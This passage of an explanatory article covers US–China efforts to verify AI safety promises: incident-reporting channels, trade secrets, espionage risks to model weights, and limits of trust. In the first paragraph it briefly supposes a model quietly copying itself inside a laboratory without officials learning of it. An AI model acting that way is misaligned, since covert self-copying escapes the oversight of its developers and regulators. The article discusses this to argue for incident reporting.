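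Even if the channel worked, each government would need to know about incidents before it could report them to the other. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. An opinion article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao argues that leading companies in neither country now supply the necessary information. No US federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents, although some states have passed such laws, and two bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. In China, TC260 has issued reporting guidelines, but their examples of serious incidents mostly involve forbidden content and leaked data. If a model quietly copied itself inside a laboratory, the officials responsible for the channel in either country might not find out.

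The talks therefore changed nothing in 2026 for anyone checking DeepSeek's promise. They could matter later, particularly if the governments publish their definitions of a serious incident or a proper pre-release test.

### Secrecy, espionage and trust

Companies can object that outside checks would expose their trade secrets. A full record of a model's tests may reveal its weaknesses, its unreleased abilities and the date of the next launch. Some details should stay private for everyone's sake, such as the questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge. But a reviewer can confirm the version, the date and whether the model passed without publishing any of this, though everyone else then has to trust the reviewer's judgement. Wang and colleagues think companies could probably disclose somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

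Espionage is a harder problem, especially for weight security. An inspector who learns how a company protects its weights also learns how someone might steal them, so neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's officials look. The Straits Times reported that a spying scandal around the American chip company Nvidia threatened to overshadow the Shenzhen meeting. Domestic inspectors could protect the weights by sharing only their conclusions, but the foreign government would then have to believe inspectors who answer to its rival. Weight security will probably be the last subject on which the two countries trust each other's claims.

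Testing a model is less dangerous than inspecting the building that houses it, because testers can send questions to the model on the company's own computers and leave without a copy. However, they may miss faults that full access would reveal.

The objection about trust is that one side will cheat while the other keeps its promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Americans worried about China often mistake its ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole picture. If she is right, better verification may not reassure people who have never decided what would be enough.

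But rivals don't need to trust each other before they start checking. The Korea Times reported that American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to avoid unsafe encounters between their forces, while the two countries were still competing over Taiwan and technology. When such talks work, it is because an accident would hurt both sides. An AI agent that shut down a hospital by mistake, an example Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA, would also hurt both sides.

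But accidents are the easier area for cooperation. Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. On that view, the two countries could realistically aim for incident reports and shared testing methods in the next few years, but not for foreign inspectors at DeepSeek.
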